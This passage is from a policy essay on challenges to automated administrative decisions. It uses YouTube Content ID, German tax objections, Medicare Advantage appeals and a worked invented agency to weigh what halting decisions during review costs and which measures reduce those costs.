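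On YouTube, many uploaders win disputes because the claimant does not respond. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that a claim expires if the claimant does not respond to a dispute within 30 days, much as an unconfirmed decision lapses. In a small study of 29 successful disputes, Berkowitz (2023) found that claimants had released eight claims and let the other 21 expire. Silence is some evidence of a weak claim, but a record company may also decide that an old video is not worth its time.

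The share of objections granted also depends on which decisions are counted. German tax offices granted 42.1% of the objections they settled in 2008, according to Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Statistik über die Einspruchsbearbeitung in den Finanzämtern im Jahr 2008* (2009). In 2021, they granted 63.4%. The 2008 total included 717,925 partial decisions, which resolve some of a taxpayer's points and leave the rest open. Excluding them raises the 2008 share to 48.4%, so they account for some of the difference. The rest could reflect better objections, worse notices or both.

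A higher challenge rate does not prove that there are more errors. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims but only 0.54% of automated ones. The article suggests that human intervention triggers more complaints. Rights holders may also make manual claims in the harder cases, which the software misses.

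Measuring the error rate requires testing decisions that nobody challenged. In *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (2026, preliminary draft), Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues did this by uploading music whose copyright status they knew. Content ID usually recognised the right piece, but it flagged nearly half of the uploads that it should have left alone, often because rights holders had supplied incomplete or unverified information. A dispute rate of half a per cent can therefore coexist with many errors. The result does not mean that half of all claims are wrong, because most flagged uploads may well contain protected music.

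An agency can estimate its error rate from the random sample of unchallenged decisions that its auditor re-examines. Suppose staff re-examine 400 of the unappealed Medicare Advantage refusals and find 80 wrong, or 20%. Adding the successful appeals gives an overall error rate of about 27%, probably between 23% and 31% given the sampling uncertainty. Without the sample, the rate could be anywhere from 9% to 98%. At two hours and £80 per refusal, the re-examination costs £32,000, which is a small price for a much narrower range.

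### Whether a halt attracts weak challenges

People with no case gain more from challenging a decision when reviews take longer. In the invented agency, someone who objects without grounds keeps £150 during a one-month review, and the agency never recovers an average of £45 of it. With a six-month backlog, that person keeps £900, and the agency never recovers £270. Slow reviews make each groundless challenge more expensive and probably attract more of them.

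It is less clear how many people act on this incentive. German tax law, as the section on public bodies explained, does not normally halt a tax bill when someone objects, yet millions of taxpayers object. At the end of 2021, tax offices had paused or suspended 1.63 million of their 2.61 million open cases, often to wait for a court ruling. Many of these taxpayers object to keep their own case open until someone else's is decided, in the hope of benefiting from a win. Such objections are tactical but may still turn out to be right. A system can therefore be flooded with challenges even when they do not automatically halt the decision.

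YouTube has something closer to a halt. According to Arnórsson and colleagues, it holds a video's advertising money during a dispute and pays it to whoever wins. Few uploaders dispute claims, so this arrangement clearly has not caused a flood of disputes. But an uploader with no case gains nothing by delaying, because he receives no money during the dispute. He can also lose the video and receive a copyright strike if he pursues an appeal and the rights holder files a successful removal request. Holding the money separately would discourage tactical challenges to a large commercial debt, but it would be no better than a suspension for the mother with the airline tickets, who needs the money for food.

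Under US tax law, a timely request for a hearing about collection generally stops the IRS from seizing property. The agency can disregard frivolous requests and impose a $5,000 penalty, which people can avoid by withdrawing the request within 30 days of a warning. Congress evidently thought abuse was serious enough to legislate against, but the penalty doesn't show how common frivolous requests are.

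A fall in the overturn rate does not prove that people are abusing the system. In the invented agency, the rate falls from 60% to 40% after the halt begins, but 5,000 of the 15,000 additional challenges succeed. The 10,000 that fail are not all tactical, since people can sincerely misunderstand the rules or lack documents. A better sign of abuse is a challenger who gives no reason, ignores every question and withdraws just before the decision. Withdrawals ended about 20% of the German objections settled in 2021, but some of those taxpayers may have accepted the tax office's explanation.

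An agency can get much better evidence by introducing the halt in stages. If half its offices start six months before the others, it can compare how many challenges succeed and fail in each group, using similar decisions from the same period. It should also record how long each review took, because a backlog may cause a rush of weak challenges.

### Ways to reduce the cost

The cheapest measures are not always the best for people with good cases. The table shows the effect of each measure on its own, using the invented agency with a one-month wait.

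| Measure | Assumption | Yearly effect on the agency's costs | Effect on people with good cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject empty challenges quickly | 5,000 people give no reason even when asked, and each case takes 15 minutes | Saves £350,000 | Shorter queues, but people who explain themselves badly may lose |
| Recover more overpayments | The unrecovered share falls from 30% to 15% | Saves £270,000 | Fear of debt deters some of them |
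| Correct whole batches | One fault causes 6,000 of the 8,000 successful challenges | Saves about £440,000 | Helps everyone affected, including those who never challenged |
| Check before issue | Ten minutes per decision catches half of 20,000 errors | Costs £347,000 | 10,000 people never receive a wrong decision |
| Concede small disputes | 5,000 challenges concern a one-off £40 | Saves at least £200,000 | They win at once |

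Quick rejection is fair only after the agency has disclosed its records and asked what is wrong with the decision. A short phone call is better than a form, because the person who wrote "I disagree" may explain on the phone that she came home by coach. If one in ten of the 5,000 people has a good case, quick rejection harms 500 of them. The statute should let anyone rejected this way revive the challenge and the halt by giving a reason within ten days.

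German asylum law long allowed quick rejection subject to an independent check. If the authority found a claim manifestly unfounded, a lawsuit did not automatically halt deportation. The applicant had one week to ask a court for a halt, which was short for someone who needed a lawyer and an interpreter. If he asked in time, the authorities could not deport him while the court considered his request.

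Replacing the automatic halt with a halt on request would save little. If the agency spent half an hour deciding each of 20,000 requests, it would pay £400,000 to avoid at most £540,000 in delay costs. It would also refuse some people who later win. A separate decision on whether to halt is easier to justify for a golf course's property tax valuation than for a £150 benefit. Dieckert describes such a case in the German state of Hesse, where the owner of a golf course asked a court to suspend the valuation. The court found serious doubts about the valuation and granted the halt.

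Interest and recoupment also work better for large sums. Germany charges half a per cent a month on suspended tax. At that rate, interest on £150 would be 75p a month, less than it would cost to collect. On a disputed fine of £1 million it would be £5,000 a month, enough for a company to notice. Benefit claimants have more to fear from repayment, which is one reason to let agencies waive repayment, as states can under Medicaid.

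Upfront fees are worse because they deter strong claims as well as weak ones. A person with a strong claim for a small sum has little reason to pay a large fee. In 2013 the British government introduced fees of up to £1,200 for employment tribunal claims, partly to discourage weak ones. Claims fell by about two-thirds, but the share that succeeded did not rise. The UK Supreme Court ruled the fees unlawful in 2017.

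Batch correction saves more when errors are more alike. In the example, staff would review 100 cases to find the common fault, pay an expert £30,000 to fix the program, and correct the remaining 5,900 cases without separate reviews. The agency should then search for everyone else affected by the fault.

German tax offices also reject objections in batches. After a top court rules against taxpayers on a legal question, the authorities can reject all remaining objections on that point with a single general order, instead of writing the same answer many times. This is reasonable for pure questions of law, provided that each person can still pursue any other objection and go to court. It would be wrong for the airline tickets, because the 1,000 families made different journeys.

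**Checks before issue** benefit the public but cost the agency more than they save it. The ten-minute check costs £667,000 and prevents 4,000 successful challenges, which saves only £320,000 in reviews, so the agency has a financial incentive to skip it. The check also protects 6,000 people who would never have challenged, which brings the net cost to about £35 for each wrong decision avoided. An automated comparison with payroll records could be much cheaper, though it would miss self-employed people.

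The agency can also make fewer decisions. Some American health insurers give doctors with a good record a "gold card", which exempts them from asking for approval. According to KFF, the government adopted a similar exemption in December 2025 for some equipment suppliers, such as those with an approval rate of at least 90%. A benefits agency could stop a program from flagging a family again on grounds that an official has already cleared. Random checks would still be necessary, since a supplier might become less careful once it no longer needs approval.

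**Limits by sum** need the most care. A review costs £80 in the example, so contesting £40 wastes money even if the agency is right. Conceding such disputes is better than denying people a halt, but the agency should concede only, say, one per person a year so that nobody can collect small sums repeatedly. The sum limit should apply to the total at stake, not the monthly payment. A benefit of £30 a month adds up to £1,080 over three years, and the people who depend on it may have the least to fall back on.

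### Who pays, and how organisations respond

The agency that makes a mistake may not pay for correcting it. In many countries, a separate tribunal hears the appeal on its own budget, while the national treasury covers overpayments. A manager who reduces checking before decisions are issued then saves money in the agency's budget but adds costs to the other two. Charging the agency for each challenge it loses puts those costs in the same budget as the savings.

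The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints about banks and insurers, is free for consumers but charges firms several hundred pounds per case after a small free allowance. A firm pays even if it wins, so it may settle a weak complaint for £200 to avoid the fee. Since April 2025 the service has also charged claims companies that bring more than a few complaints a year, with a lower charge when they win. This discourages them from submitting weak complaints in bulk without charging people who complain for themselves.

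Fixed costs weigh most heavily on small firms. Suppose a decision log costs £5,000 a year. That is 5p per decision for the agency with 100,000 adverse decisions, but £100 per decision for a letting agency that rejects 50 tenants, and reviews would cost extra. In a firm with two employees, both may have taken part in the original decision, leaving nobody else to review it. Exempting small firms completely would leave their customers unprotected, and a large company could exploit the exemption by having small contractors issue its decisions. It would be better to let small firms share an outside reviewer and to make software vendors supply the log.

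Higher costs should encourage organisations to improve their systems, but experience with Medicare Advantage suggests that appeals alone may not be enough. Insurers lost more than eight in ten appeals every year from 2019 to 2024, yet they refused 7.7% of requests in 2024, up from 7.4% in 2022. Almost nine in ten refusals are never appealed, so an insurer can lose most appeals and still save money by refusing.

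An apparent improvement in refusal rates may partly reflect how they are measured. In 2024, UnitedHealth handled 1.0 requests per member and refused 12.8% of them, while Elevance handled 3.0 and refused 4.2%, so both issued about 13 refusals per 100 members. A regulator that looked only at refusal rates would think Elevance three times as lenient. Either company could lower its rate by requiring approval for more treatments that it always allows.

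A fixed payment to everyone who wins a challenge gives the agency a stronger incentive to check its decisions. If the hypothetical agency owed £200 for each successful challenge, the ten-minute check would cost £667,000 but save £800,000 in payments and £320,000 in reviews. The payment would also spare people from having to prove their losses. But officials could reject good challenges to protect their budget, so reviewers should not report to the managers who make the payments.

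Some organisations may abandon automation. With a one-month wait, the halt adds £17.40 to the cost of each adverse decision, enough to pay an official for 26 minutes. If the halt applies only to automated decisions and an official could do the same work in less than 26 minutes, switching to manual decisions saves money. With a six-month backlog, that threshold rises to 67 minutes. An agency could instead let the software approve straightforward claims and leave refusals to officials. This would keep much of the saving, since few people would complain about an automated approval.

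The agency's cheapest response is to add token reviewers. Having employees spend two minutes approving each of the 100,000 decisions would cost £133,000 a year. If that were enough to take the decisions outside the law, the agency would avoid £1.74 million in extra costs. This incentive is another reason to make the halt depend on the automated flag. The agency could still save £1.52 million by cutting reviews of challenged decisions from two hours to six minutes, and only tests with known errors would reliably show how many more errors the shorter reviews missed.
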